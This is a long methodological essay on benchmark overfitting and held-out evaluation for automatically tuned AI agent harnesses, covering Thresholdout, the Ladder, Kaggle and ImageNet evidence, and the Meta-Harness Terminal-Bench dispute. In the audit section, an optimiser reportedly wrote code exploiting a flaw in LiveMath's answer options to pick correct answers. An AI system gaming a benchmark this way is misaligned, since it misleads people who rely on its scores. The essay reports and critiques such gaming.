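2. If the two differ by less than the threshold, plus or minus some random noise, the program returns the training score. The developer learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout score with noise added, and takes one unit from the budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

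The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for limiting how much any one example can affect what a program reveals. Because no answer depends much on any one holdout example, the developer can't fit the system to those examples. This guarantees that, with high probability, every answer until the budget runs out is within a chosen error of the true rate, however the developer picks the versions. The number of versions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them overfit the training set.

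Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, is for leaderboards, where people mainly care about the best score so far. The organiser chooses a step size, such as one point, and then does the following for each submission:

1. Compute its score and keep it private.
2. If it beats the best published score by more than the step, publish it, rounded to the nearest step, as the new best.
3. Otherwise show the old best score again.

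A best score that has to rise by at least a point each time can rise only about a hundred times. Nearly all the replies are therefore "no change", so there are few possible sequences of replies. That limits the number of different systems an entrant could have built in response, so the fixed-list argument works again. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, not the score of every submission. It holds for any number of submissions *k*, with an error that scales roughly as (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), where *n* is the number of tasks. Because of the cube root, halving the error takes about eight times as many tasks, compared with four times as many for an ordinary test.

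Putting numbers into the formulas gives the test-set size that each proof needs for an error of at most 10 points with 95% confidence.

| How the developer gets results | Tasks needed for 60 versions | Tasks needed for 1,000 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Writes every version before seeing any score | 390 | 530 |
| Sees the exact score of each version before writing the next | 31,000 | 670,000 |
| Sees only what the Ladder publishes | 32,000 | 43,000 |
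| Uses Thresholdout with the smallest budget | 1.3 million | 1.7 million |

The row for exact scores comes from counting every sequence of pass counts the developer might receive. With sixty versions, the Ladder's proof requires as many tasks as that crude count, and it requires fewer only with far more submissions. All the adaptive figures are worst cases that cover even a developer deliberately attacking the test, so smaller test sets may be enough in practice. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use. With looser settings and 10,000 holdout examples, Thresholdout still prevented the false 63% result.

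Neither method helps much with a benchmark of 89 tasks. If a developer split it into a training half and a holdout half, the difference between an untuned version's two scores would have a standard deviation of almost 10 points from chance alone. That difference would exceed a 4-point threshold about two times in three, and the budget would soon be used up.

Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder with no step size to choose. It publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. In the benchmark with 30 uncertain tasks, that means solving at least four more tasks than the previous best. The rule is an unproven heuristic, but it is easy to apply by hand. They tried it on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, and the ranking barely changed. That contest had little overfitting, so the trial mainly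 showed that the method does no harm.

*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder itself can overfit severely when the test set is small. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) presents another attack that biases the Ladder, and shows that adding random noise to the comparisons blocks the attack and lowers the guaranteed bound on the error to roughly 1/*n*^0.4.

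### Why heavily reused benchmarks held up

By these worst-case standards, machine learning's test scores should have become unreliable long ago. Researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same public test sets for about a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new ones for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They went back to the original sources of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs, and repeated the original selection and labelling as closely as they could. They then ran a wide range of published models on the resulting 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 new ImageNet images.

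All the models scored lower on the new test images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The pattern of these drops does not fit overfitting. The newest models had been through the most rounds of tuning, so overfitting should have made them drop the most, but on CIFAR-10 they dropped the least. The best one fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an old method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point gained on the original test came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones. If the original gains had been luck, these figures would have been below 1.

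Recht and colleagues think the new images were simply harder. They could move ImageNet accuracy from about 12 points below the original to 2 points above it just by changing how readily crowd workers had to recognise an image as an example of its label. They also point out that their test can't rule out reuse having inflated every model's score by the same amount, because that would produce the same ranking and slopes.

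Kaggle's contests allow a cleaner comparison because Kaggle usually divides a contest's test set at random into a public part, used for the scores entrants see during the contest, and a private part, used for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, the average difference was under 2 points, and it was about as often negative as positive. Even among the top tenth of submissions, whose entrants had the most to gain from tuning to the public score, the excess was typically under a point. In the Allstate insurance contest, which had 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public examples, the leaders' public scores were about 1 point too high. If that many submissions were equally good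 and independent, chance alone would make the best public score about 0.8 points too high.

Five of the accuracy contests had larger gaps. Three of them had small test sets, one had recordings from only seven people, and one had a public part that wasn't a random sample of the whole. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against such gaps. Small test sets didn't always produce them, since a contest with 50 public examples and 1,770 submissions isn't among the five. The contest with the most submissions, 35,247, would be the most interesting case, but Roelofs and colleagues give the size of its public test set as 249,344 examples in the main text and 696 in the appendix. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which covers the site's first 15 years, also finds that public and private scores generally move together, with considerable variation.

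Individual entrants can still overfit. In a 2014 contest to detect the Higgs boson, Lubos Motl's team led the public ranking but finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had been adjusting its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and that its results show a sharp peak on the public data but not on the private data.

There are several plausible reasons why this doesn't happen more often. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who act only on clear improvements over the previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule. When the models tested are similar, luck raises the best score less. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt showed in 2019 that having many possible answers also helps, because ruling out one of a thousand labels reveals much less about the right answer than ruling out one of two.

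Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the Ladder, has written a book about this puzzle, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to the description on Agenda Bookshop's page, the book concludes that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, more than the measurement of any one of them. This fits the ImageNet result well, because if reuse adds six points to every score, the ranking is still correct. But inflation matters to someone who needs the score itself, for instance to decide whether an agent has passed a 60% threshold for release, or who is comparing a heavily tuned system with an untuned one.

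### Squeezing a strategy into sixteen tokens

The June 2026 experiment by Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, that successful strategies are simple enough to contain very little information about the test. A fresh agent rebuilt models from short notes without any validation data, so anything the original agent had learned from the validation set, over up to several hundred rounds, could reach the fresh agent only through the notes.

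In one case the original agent had made about thirty non-standard choices in training a small language model. The fresh agent matched its performance using a 16-token note that listed such things as the network's size, the optimiser and the batch size. With 8 tokens, performance dropped sharply. With no note, the fresh agent only matched the original's first-round performance, so the notes did contain useful information. Sixteen tokens seem too few to have also captured the quirks of a large validation set.

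The explanation also passed a test that could have refuted it. Notes of 128 tokens failed to reproduce the validation score at all 38 of the overfitted checkpoints from the stress test. They also failed at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, so this failure is a good warning sign of overfitting but doesn't prove it.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. For a 32-token note, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 validation examples, the guarantee allows an error of about 20 points, and it covers only the rebuilt model. The better evidence is that validation and holdout scores stayed close in ordinary use. But those validation sets were large, and a tuned harness can contain thousands of tokens of code and instructions, which is plenty of room for details of particular tasks.

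### The larger gaps in prompt optimisation

Results from prompt tuning are much less reassuring. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, in which a language model reads earlier instructions with their scores and proposes better ones. Accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher on the examples used for tuning than on the test examples. The tuned instructions still mostly beat human-written ones on the test examples, so some of the improvement was real.

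*Revisiting OPRO* (2024), a replication, describes the search on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. The search ran for 100 rounds, with eight new instructions in each, and scored them on 3.5% of the training problems, or about 260. The optimiser received the twenty best instructions so far and three example problems. If 800 independent instructions all had a true accuracy of 70%, the best score would be about 9 points too high on 260 problems and about 20 points too high on 50. Selection alone could therefore produce gaps of the size that Yang and colleagues report, although similarity between instructions would reduce the effect and adaptive search could increase it.

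OPRO and ImageNet have more in common than the sizes of their gaps suggest. When Yang and colleagues set aside a validation set, its scores rose and fell with the tuning scores, so they chose not to use one by default. They reasoned that overfitting does less harm if it affects every instruction about equally, because the instruction that does best on the tuning examples will still tend to do best elsewhere. This is a reasonable way to choose an instruction, but it doesn't show that the tuning score is accurate.

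The number of tasks explains most of the difference between the two bodies of evidence. Several Kaggle contests had far more submissions than OPRO had instructions, but much smaller gaps, because they scored each submission on thousands of examples or more. Going from 60 to 1,000 candidates raises the bias by only about 40% if the optimiser is just choosing among them. The number of candidates matters more when each one builds on the last, and automatic optimisers can easily try hundreds.

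The effect of richer feedback is harder to quantify, because most of the reassuring studies gave participants little feedback. Kaggle entrants saw one overall score for each submission, and agents in the ordinary runs of the compression experiment saw a score or a single bit. The agents could read the validation examples only in the stress test, where they overfitted badly. An optimiser that reads full execution traces from fewer than a hundred tasks gets rich feedback from a small test, so the ImageNet retests and the Kaggle study offer little evidence that its score will hold up on new tasks.

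## Choosing which tasks to tune on and which to hold back

A score on tasks not used for tuning avoids the inflation described above, so the developer must first choose which tasks to hold back. If the benchmark comes with a development split, it is simplest to tune on that and keep the official test split for scoring.

This only works if the test tasks stay out of development altogether. AppWorld, a benchmark of errands that span several simulated apps, has official training and test tasks. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its own harness after studying its failures on 90 training tasks. They used another 90 tasks, from the official test partitions, to decide which rewrites to keep, so those tasks can't give an independent score for the finished harness.

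### Dividing once and freezing the result

If a benchmark has no official split, the best time to make one is before the first run, when nobody knows which tasks the system fails. The developer assigns tasks to each part at random, records the random seed, and saves the list of task identifiers where the optimiser can't change it. Redrawing the split after seeing results, and reporting the split with the best score, is another form of repeated testing.

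A purely random draw can put too many hard tasks in one group. Stratifying prevents this by drawing separately from the easy, medium and hard tasks. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) divides the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 this way, with 18 for making changes to the system, 18 for choosing among its versions and 53 for the final test.

If tasks have no difficulty labels, results from a baseline run can be used to balance the split. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes automatic prompt tuning for contract review and code assessment. A program ran each test suite once with the untuned prompt, then split the suite so that both parts had the same share of passes. Running every task before the split does little harm if the program draws at random within the passed and failed groups and nobody reads the held-out results.

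The checker has to stay fixed too. For the *VERSE* experiments, Wang and colleagues saved a snapshot of every task environment so that the checker couldn't change partway through. Before developing their method, they set aside 110 bug-fixing tasks for the final test. They later dropped two because the official solutions failed the checker, which is a fair reason because it doesn't depend on how the tuned system performed.

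Other filters change what the score means. *Evo-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models can improve a harness for search, office and general agent tasks. It drops every task whose "sensitivity" is zero or negative, which seems to mean that a better harness doesn't help, and takes a stratified sample of the rest. The optimiser can request scores only on a validation set, and the frozen harness then runs on a separate suite. Filtering this way is sensible for comparing optimisers, because tasks that no harness can affect only add noise. But the average gain will probably be larger than on a random sample of the same work.

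### Keeping related tasks on one side

Bugs from the same code repository share build commands, test conventions and often the same few files. Questions written from one template or about one document also resemble each other. If related tasks fall on both sides of the split, an optimiser can pick up a trick from one and use it on another, and the gain will look like general skill in the held-out score. The remedy is to assign whole repositories, templates or documents to one side. Woody Bledsoe's split of handwriting samples around 1960 already did this, because the ten people who wrote the test samples had contributed nothing to the training set.

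Zhang and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach with SWE-bench Verified. They used 100 bugs, 67 for tuning and 33 held out, sampled in proportion to each repository's size. This makes the two groups similar, but probably puts the largest repositories in both. This split suits a company that is tuning an agent for its own code and wants to know how it will handle further bugs there. Results on the held-out bugs are weaker evidence of how the agent will do on unfamiliar code.

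In the *VERSE* experiments, the March 2026 test tasks share no repository with the tuning or validation tasks, and a search for overlapping text found none. However, Wang and colleagues disclose that three of the 107 tasks in the July test set come from a repository they had also used in tuning.

Related tasks also make a test less precise than its size suggests. If each group contains *m* tasks and results within a group have correlation ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). For 200 held-out tasks split evenly across ten repositories, with a correlation of 0.1, the factor is √2.9, or about 1.7, so the test is about as precise as one with 69 unrelated tasks. Holding back many small repositories is therefore better than holding back a few large ones.

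### Matching the held-out test to the claim

A random held-out set supports claims about other tasks from the same source, but developers often want to claim more. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) distinguish four levels of generality and argue that the broader the intended use, the more the held-out tasks should differ from the tuning tasks. They reviewed 33 agent benchmarks by this standard.

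| What the agent should handle | What to hold back | Benchmarks with a suitable held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of task, conditions unchanged | More tasks from the same source | 1 of 2 |
| One kind of task as conditions change | Tasks from changed conditions, such as a redesigned website | 4 of 10 |
| Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole kinds of task | 3 of 18 |
| Tasks in any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 3 |

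The count was generous, because it included benchmarks whose makers had only said that they planned such a set.

Kapoor and colleagues' main example is STeP, an agent tested on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of six websites. STeP scored 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next agent at the time, with the help of procedures written by hand for WebArena's tasks. To find a Reddit user's profile, for instance, it added a fixed suffix and the user's name to the site's address. Holding back some of the 812 tasks might not have revealed that STeP relied on details of these sites, because the same procedure would have worked on the held-back tasks too. Testing it on a redesigned site or a seventh one would have revealed this. Kapoor and colleagues add that STeP's developers were studying how to combine known procedures, so the design made sense for their purpose.

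Later tasks are a convenient test of changed conditions, but they may be harder. The untuned harness in the *VERSE* experiments solved 34.0% of the March tasks but only 27.4% of the July tasks, which were mostly non-Python. A tuned system's score on later tasks therefore means little unless the untuned system has also run on them. Measured against the untuned harness, the gain from Meta-Harness, an existing optimiser, fell from 5.2 points in March to 1.2 in July, while the gain from the best *VERSE* harness rose from 8.3 to 10.3. Each gain is uncertain by several points, so the contrast is only suggestive.

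Moving to another domain is a much harder test. Wang and colleagues took ten harnesses that various optimisers had tuned on bug fixing with a smaller model, and ran them unchanged on Terminal-Bench. All ten scored 0.4 to 10.1 points below the untuned harness. Results were mixed when harnesses tuned on terminal tasks were run on bug fixing.

Tuning on several benchmarks at once may help. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, a model improved its harness using 60 tasks from each of five benchmarks. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the average held-out score on those benchmarks rose by 5.0 points (95% interval 1.5 to 8.6). The average score on five other benchmarks, which were not used for tuning, rose by 12.5 points.

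Tuning seemed to help more on unfamiliar work because nearly all the gain came from one research benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus. The starting harness crashed there in 65 of 100 tasks because long search results exceeded the model's input limit. The tuned harness shortens long outputs, and the score rose from 34% to 90%. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, with an interval that includes zero. Two of those four involve work on code repositories, as one of the tuning benchmarks did, so they aren't new domains in the sense of the table above.

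### How many tasks to hold back

The standard error formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) shows how much each extra held-out task reduces the uncertainty in the pass rate. The table uses a pass rate of 63%. Its last column applies when two versions get different results on 15% of the tasks, with each version passing about half of those.

| Held-out tasks | Value of one task | Standard error of one score | Standard error of a difference, separate sets of tasks | Standard error of a difference, same tasks |
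|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5 points | 17.1 | 24.1 | 13.7 |
| 19 | 5.3 | 11.1 | 15.7 | 8.9 |
| 34 | 2.9 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 6.6 |
| 53 | 1.9 | 6.6 | 9.4 | 5.3 |
| 108 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

The optimiser can't learn from tasks that the developer holds back. If a fixable fault shows up in 5% of tasks, a search set of 45 tasks has a 90% chance of including at least one example, but a set of 18 has only a 60% chance. Changing the division of Terminal-Bench from the 45/10/34 mentioned earlier to 18/18/53 lowers the standard error from 8.3 points to 6.6 but makes rare faults easier to miss. I expect a researcher comparing optimisers to prefer 18/18/53, and a company that mostly wants a better product to prefer 45/10/34.

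A search set that is too small also makes overfitting more likely. Wahi tuned the prompt of an AI judge until the judge matched the reference scores for 80% of 15 code directories. On the full set of 54, it matched only 51.9%. If the 15 are among the 54, as the description suggests, the judge matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of that drop may have another cause, because a model produced the reference scores for most of the 54, while people scored a subset of 15.

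Sometimes a developer can avoid this trade-off by tuning on different tasks. For Terminal-Bench, Wang and colleagues tuned on 104 tasks from the first generation of the benchmark, which shares no tasks with the second. This left all 89 current tasks for the final test, so their score covers the same tasks as everyone else's.

### Comparing versions fairly

As the table shows, comparing two versions on the same tasks is far more precise than comparing them on separate sets, because luck in the choice of tasks affects both scores alike. Only tasks on which the versions disagree help show which is better, so a developer can count how many tasks the new version fixed and how many it broke. If neither version is better, each disagreement is like a coin toss. Five fixed and none broken would then happen about once in 32 tries, while five fixed and three broken would be unremarkable.

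Wahi acknowledges that a small test can show little. The largest suite had 81 contract-editing cases for tuning and 19 held out for testing. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the tuning cases and 10.5 points on the held-out cases, and this is the only result from which Wahi argues that the improvement carries over to new cases. The other held-out sets had four to eight cases, enough to reveal a collapse in the pass rate but little else. Wahi holds back no cases from suites with fewer than twenty.

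The distinction is reasonable, but a rise of 10.5 points on 19 cases is only two cases. If tuning had no real effect and two cases changed, both would improve by chance one time in four. A real improvement is more plausible because the score rose similarly on the tuning cases, and because Wahi observed that rerunning an unchanged suite usually moved the result by at most one case. I think this is encouraging evidence of some improvement, but very weak evidence of its size.

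Running the system several times on each task reduces the error from random variation between runs, but not the error from the choice of tasks. Published margins often cover only one of these two sources of error. *VERSE* reports a score of 34.0% ± 0.8 points for the untuned harness, but that margin covers only the variation between three runs on the same 108 tasks. The uncertainty from the choice of tasks is as much as 4.6 points. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* reports intervals that do cover the choice of tasks. They come from redrawing each benchmark's tasks at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and comparing both harnesses on the same redrawn tasks each time. Each interval contains the middle 95% of the differences between the harnesses.

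Reruns are just as useful during tuning. When Wang and colleagues reran validation tasks whose results had changed after an edit, half of the changes disappeared. The remaining changes included 148 fixes and 134 new failures, so counting only newly solved tasks would greatly overstate the benefit of most edits.

Chance also affects the tuning itself, and retesting one finished harness cannot show how much. With a smaller model, Wang and colleagues ran the HarnessX optimiser three times from the same starting point. The resulting harnesses solved 26.5%, 30.9% and 27.8% of the test tasks, against 28.7% for the untuned one. A developer who had tuned only once could have reported a two-point gain or a two-point loss. The three *VERSE* runs were much closer together, at 32.4%, 33.0% and 33.0%. The headline *VERSE* score of 42.3% comes from a single tuning run with another model, so its 3-point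 lead over the best alternative deserves less confidence than the repeated comparison.

### Rotating the held-out part

With a small benchmark, a developer can use every task for both tuning and testing, as long as no single run does both with the same task. This method is called cross-validation. For Terminal-Bench it might go as follows:

1. Divide the 89 tasks into five parts of 17 or 18, keeping related tasks together.
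2. Hold back the first part and run the whole tuning procedure on the other four, including the choice of the best version.
3. Score the chosen version on the first part.
4. Start again from the untuned system with the second part held back, and continue until each part has had its turn.

Every task then has a result from a harness that was not tuned on it. The combined score covers 89 tasks, so its standard error is about 5.1 points, compared with 8.3 for a single test on 34. The true standard error is somewhat larger, because the five harnesses come from overlapping sets of tuning tasks. If the developer tunes once on all 89 tasks and only rotates the scoring, the rotation doesn't help, because the harness has been tuned on every task it is scored on.

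The main drawback is cost. Each GPT-5.6 Sol tuning run in the mixed-benchmark experiment cost between $203 and $650, so five would cost roughly $1,000 to $3,300 before testing. The result also describes the tuning procedure on average, not one particular harness. A developer would normally tune once more on all the tasks, release that version, and report the rotated score as an estimate of its expected performance. Rotation suits automatic optimisers, which can start afresh each round, better than people, who can't forget the failed tasks they read in earlier rounds.

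### When the held-out tasks decide which edits stay

Recent designs differ most in whether they reserve separate tasks for choosing among versions.

| Design | Tasks for making changes | Tasks for choosing what to keep | Tasks for the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, *VERSE* | 110 | 50 | 108, then 107 newer ones |
| *The Resolution Hypothesis* | 18 | 18 | 53 |
| Wahi, largest suite | 81 | The same 81 | 19 |
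| *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* | 60 from each of five benchmarks | None | 29 to 100 from each, plus five unseen benchmarks |
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 67 | The same 67, plus 33 | The same 67 and 33 |

Zhang and colleagues' 33 "held-out" tasks are in fact a selection set, because they keep an edit only if the number of passes falls in neither group of tasks and rises in at least one. The model proposing edits never sees transcripts from the 33 tasks, but their score is still open to selection bias. An edit with no effect would pass this rule roughly 30% of the time, if random variation in the two groups is independent. The rule also rejects edits that appear to make either group worse, so it is unsurprising that all nine combinations of model and benchmark improved on both groups.

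The size of each gain is more informative. On the 33 tasks, with two attempts at each, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B went from 12 successes to 26, which is more than this kind of selection could easily produce. GLM-5 went from 32 to 33, which is not evidence of improvement. A third group of tasks, unused until the end, would have shown how much of the improvement was real.

Wang and colleagues ran a version of Self-Harness with a sealed test. The tuned harness solved 29.6% of the March tasks, compared with 34.0% for the untuned one. With a smaller model, three tuning runs averaged 29.3%, compared with 28.7% without tuning. These results aren't a fair trial of the original Self-Harness, because the researchers kept only its way of summarising failures and replaced its models and its rule for accepting edits.

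Tuning without a selection set can leave harmful edits in place. In the mixed-benchmark experiment, the optimiser kept any edit that ran without crashing and stayed within a limit on added code. This left the held-out tasks untouched, but some harmful edits remained, and the harness that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote for itself ended 9.2 points below its starting score. In 15 of 18 runs in the *VERSE* experiments, the version with the best validation score did at least as well on the March test as the last version. It scored up to 6.8 points higher, and in the other three runs it trailed by at most 1.6 points. Setting aside some tasks for selection therefore seems worthwhile when there are enough of them.

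## Tuning and scoring on the same small benchmark

Some developers let the optimiser learn from every task in a benchmark and then report the score on those same tasks. This is easiest to justify when the benchmark is small and each run is expensive. In 2026 researchers disagreed about doing this with Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as repairing a damaged database. The dispute began with Meta-Harness, a system that rewrites harnesses automatically.

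### How Meta-Harness searches

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, give the job of improving a harness to a coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.6. The search goes as follows:

1. A program runs a few existing harnesses on the search tasks. It gives each harness a folder with its source code, its scores and a full trace of every run.
2. The coding agent searches the folders, forms a theory of why runs failed, and writes one or more new harnesses, each a single Python file.
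3. A quick check rejects any file that doesn't load properly. A separate program runs the rest on the search tasks and saves the results in new folders.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the researchers take the harnesses that no other candidate beats on both accuracy and cost, and run them on the final test. If they need a single winner, they choose it by its search score.

The agent gets far more feedback than earlier optimisers did. On Terminal-Bench it read a median of 82 files per round, and about 40% of them were execution traces. One evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of logs, while the earlier methods Lee and colleagues list used at most about 26,000 tokens per step.

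They tested whether the extra feedback helps on text classification, such as identifying a disease from a description of symptoms. When the agent could see only earlier code and scores, its median harness reached 34.6%. Adding model-written summaries of the runs raised the median only to 34.9%. With the full traces, the median was 50.0% and the best harness reached 56.7%.

The ablation scores come from the search examples, so they can't distinguish finding real faults from fitting those examples. A held-out test gives some reassurance, because the harness that Lee and colleagues selected scored 48.6%, against 40.9% for ACE, the best hand-designed alternative. The selected harness's test score was about 8 points below the best search score, but that may be because the test examples are harder.

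### A lead of one or two tasks

For Terminal-Bench, the search started from two strong public harnesses, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA. There was no separate test set.

| Model | Meta-Harness | Comparison | Lead in points | Lead in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.4% | Terminus-KIRA, 74.7% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.6% | Goose, 35.5% | 2.1 | 1.9 |

With Haiku, this was the highest score on the leaderboard. With Opus, it was second to ForgeCode's 81.8%, which Lee and colleagues could not reproduce from the public code. Leads this small could easily come from selection. In the earlier calculation, picking the best of ten equally good, independent versions of a system added about 7.5 points on 89 tasks. The bias here is probably much smaller, because the versions were similar and the researchers ran the winner again for the leaderboard. But even a small bias could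 produce a 1.7-point lead.

The winning change itself looks useful. The first six candidates all scored below the starting harness, mostly after edits to its prompt or to its rules for finishing a task. The seventh left those unchanged and added about 80 lines that run one command before the model starts. The output lists the available files, programming languages and package managers, which saves the model two to four turns of exploration. None of this depends on a particular task. Compared with Terminus-KIRA, the new harness gained on seven tasks, mostly ones that need specialised software. Its overall lead was only one and a half tasks, so either those gains were partial or it scored lower on other tasks.

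The amount of tuning is harder to determine. In a later workshop version, Lee and colleagues say the Terminal-Bench search tried ten candidates, cost about $700 and took 40 to 48 hours. But in the tenth round the agent used a finding from an earlier search, in which telling the model not to clean up certain files had apparently added 18 points. So the tuning on the benchmark wasn't limited to these ten candidates.

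In the search log, the starting harness scores 64.4%, ten points below the leaderboard score for Terminus-KIRA. The scores listed for the first few versions are all whole multiples of 1/90, and no number of complete passes through 89 tasks, from one to five, would produce all of them. The search may therefore have used a smaller, harder group of tasks with several attempts at each. If so, some of the 89 tasks were in effect held out, and a separate score on those would be very informative.

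### The argument for using every task

Lee and colleagues defend their choice partly by calling Terminal-Bench a "discovery problem", where the aim is to find one good solution to a known problem, such as a shorter route through a fixed set of cities. The route doesn't have to work for other cities. Likewise, if the aim is to find a harness that does well on these 89 tasks, the score on those tasks is the right measure of success. But most readers will take a higher leaderboard score as a sign of a better agent, which is a broader claim than this argument supports.

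They also point out that other teams tune on Terminal-Bench and have written publicly about it. This reasonably answers a complaint about unfair competition. If every entrant tunes about equally hard, the ranking may still mean something, as it did for the heavily reused image benchmarks. But the fact that other teams tune too doesn't make anyone's score a better estimate of performance on new tasks.

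Their remaining reason is that, with so few tasks, a split would weaken the search. This concern has some merit. With Opus, Terminus-KIRA fails about 22 of the 89 tasks, so an optimiser working on a random half would have about 11 failed tasks to learn from. That half would contain about 45 tasks in total, fewer than the 50 to 100 search examples Lee and colleagues used in their classification experiments.

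Other results suggest that a search can still work well with a smaller search set. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) describes a search that tests each version on only some of the available tasks, avoiding those that every version solves or that none can. On text classification, it did better with 20% of the usual evaluation budget than a search that used every task each time. The chosen tasks change as the harness improves, so this differs from permanently holding back 80% of them, but it does suggest that many evaluations give the optimiser little useful information.

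*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tuned a harness on only three research tasks, for four rounds. The average score rose by 0.12 on those tasks and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same kind, with no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task. The tuning therefore helped on similar tasks, but only half as much as the tuning score suggested.

Held-back tasks can also improve the final choice of harness. *Harness-Delta Attribution* compares choosing among Meta-Harness candidates by search score with choosing by score on separate validation tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, using validation tasks raised the average held-out score by 8.5 points. But across 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the held-out score rose in ten and fell in six.

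The workshop version of *Meta-Harness* claims less for the Terminal-Bench result, describing it as "automated benchmark adaptation" and warning readers not to treat it as an independent estimate of generalisation. It also drops the statement that searching and scoring on the same tasks is standard practice, though it still cites the other teams. The ICML conference abstract reports the Terminal-Bench lead without that warning, so someone who reads only the abstract won't know that the search and the score used the same benchmark.

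### Looking for task-specific text

As a safeguard, Lee and colleagues read the evolved harnesses and ran automatic searches for text specific to particular tasks. They argue that overfitting is easier to see in code than in a model's weights, because a hard-coded answer or a long chain of special cases stands out. That is true of crude cases but less so of a general-looking rule that happens to suit the benchmark, such as the advice in an earlier example to look for units just above the table.

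*Harness-Delta Attribution* reports audits in which an AI agent examined tuned harnesses and people reviewed its findings. One audit covered LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice questions on research mathematics. In 21 of the 35 questions used for tuning, one option says that another option is right but that a stronger result is possible, and this option is always the correct answer. During tuning, Meta-Harness wrote code to find and pick it. The audit caught this, but a held-out test would have missed it because the test questions have the same flaw. With the smallest model, the tuned harness correctly answered all 53 test questions that had such an option, but only 22 of the other 71.

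On SWE-bench Verified, the held-out test caught a problem that the audit missed. For two of the four models, Meta-Harness gained 8.3 and 12.5 points on the search tasks, and the auditors found no shortcuts or extra computation. But both harnesses did worse than the original on held-out tasks. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a gain will carry over.

In their other two experiments, Lee and colleagues tested on new data instead of relying on audits. For classification, besides the held-out test, they tried the chosen harness on nine new datasets, where it averaged 73.1% against 70.2% for ACE. For mathematics, they tuned a harness that looks up solved problems, then tested it on 200 new olympiad-level problems with five models. Accuracy was on average 4.7 points higher than with no examples and 1.3 points higher than with an ordinary keyword search. They describe all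 five models as held out, but they had used one of them to choose the harness. Without that model, the average gain over no examples is slightly larger, at 5.1 points. These experiments are better evidence for Meta-Harness as a method than the Terminal-Bench score is.

### Comparing harness search with simply trying again

An automatic search runs every task many times, and an agent that gets more tries will solve more tasks even if its harness stays the same. Measuring how much the search adds therefore requires a matched-budget baseline, in which the original harness gets the same number of tries. Wang and colleagues ran this comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, first released in July 2026.

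They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method started from the same minimal harness, with a single tool for running commands, and had a budget of five attempts per task:

- Repeated sampling makes five independent attempts and picks one.
- Sequential refinement also makes five attempts, but before each new one the model reads a summary of the last.
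- Harness evolution tries five successive versions of one shared harness, each on all the tasks.
- Harness scaling gives every task its own harness and revises it after each attempt.

The researchers ran each method with and without the benchmark's unit tests. With the tests, the methods could use the results to make improvements and to choose a winner. Without them, the model had to evaluate its own work. The scores are averages over the three models.

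| Method | Pass@1 without tests | Pass@1 with tests | Solved at least once in five, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
| Repeated sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

The 69.7% for harness evolution and the 82.0% for repeated sampling measure different things. Repeated sampling makes five attempts and uses the tests to pick the best, so its "pass@1" is really pass@5, while the evolved harness gets a single attempt. The 82.0% is therefore relevant only to people who will also have the tests, and for them sampling is the better use of five attempts.

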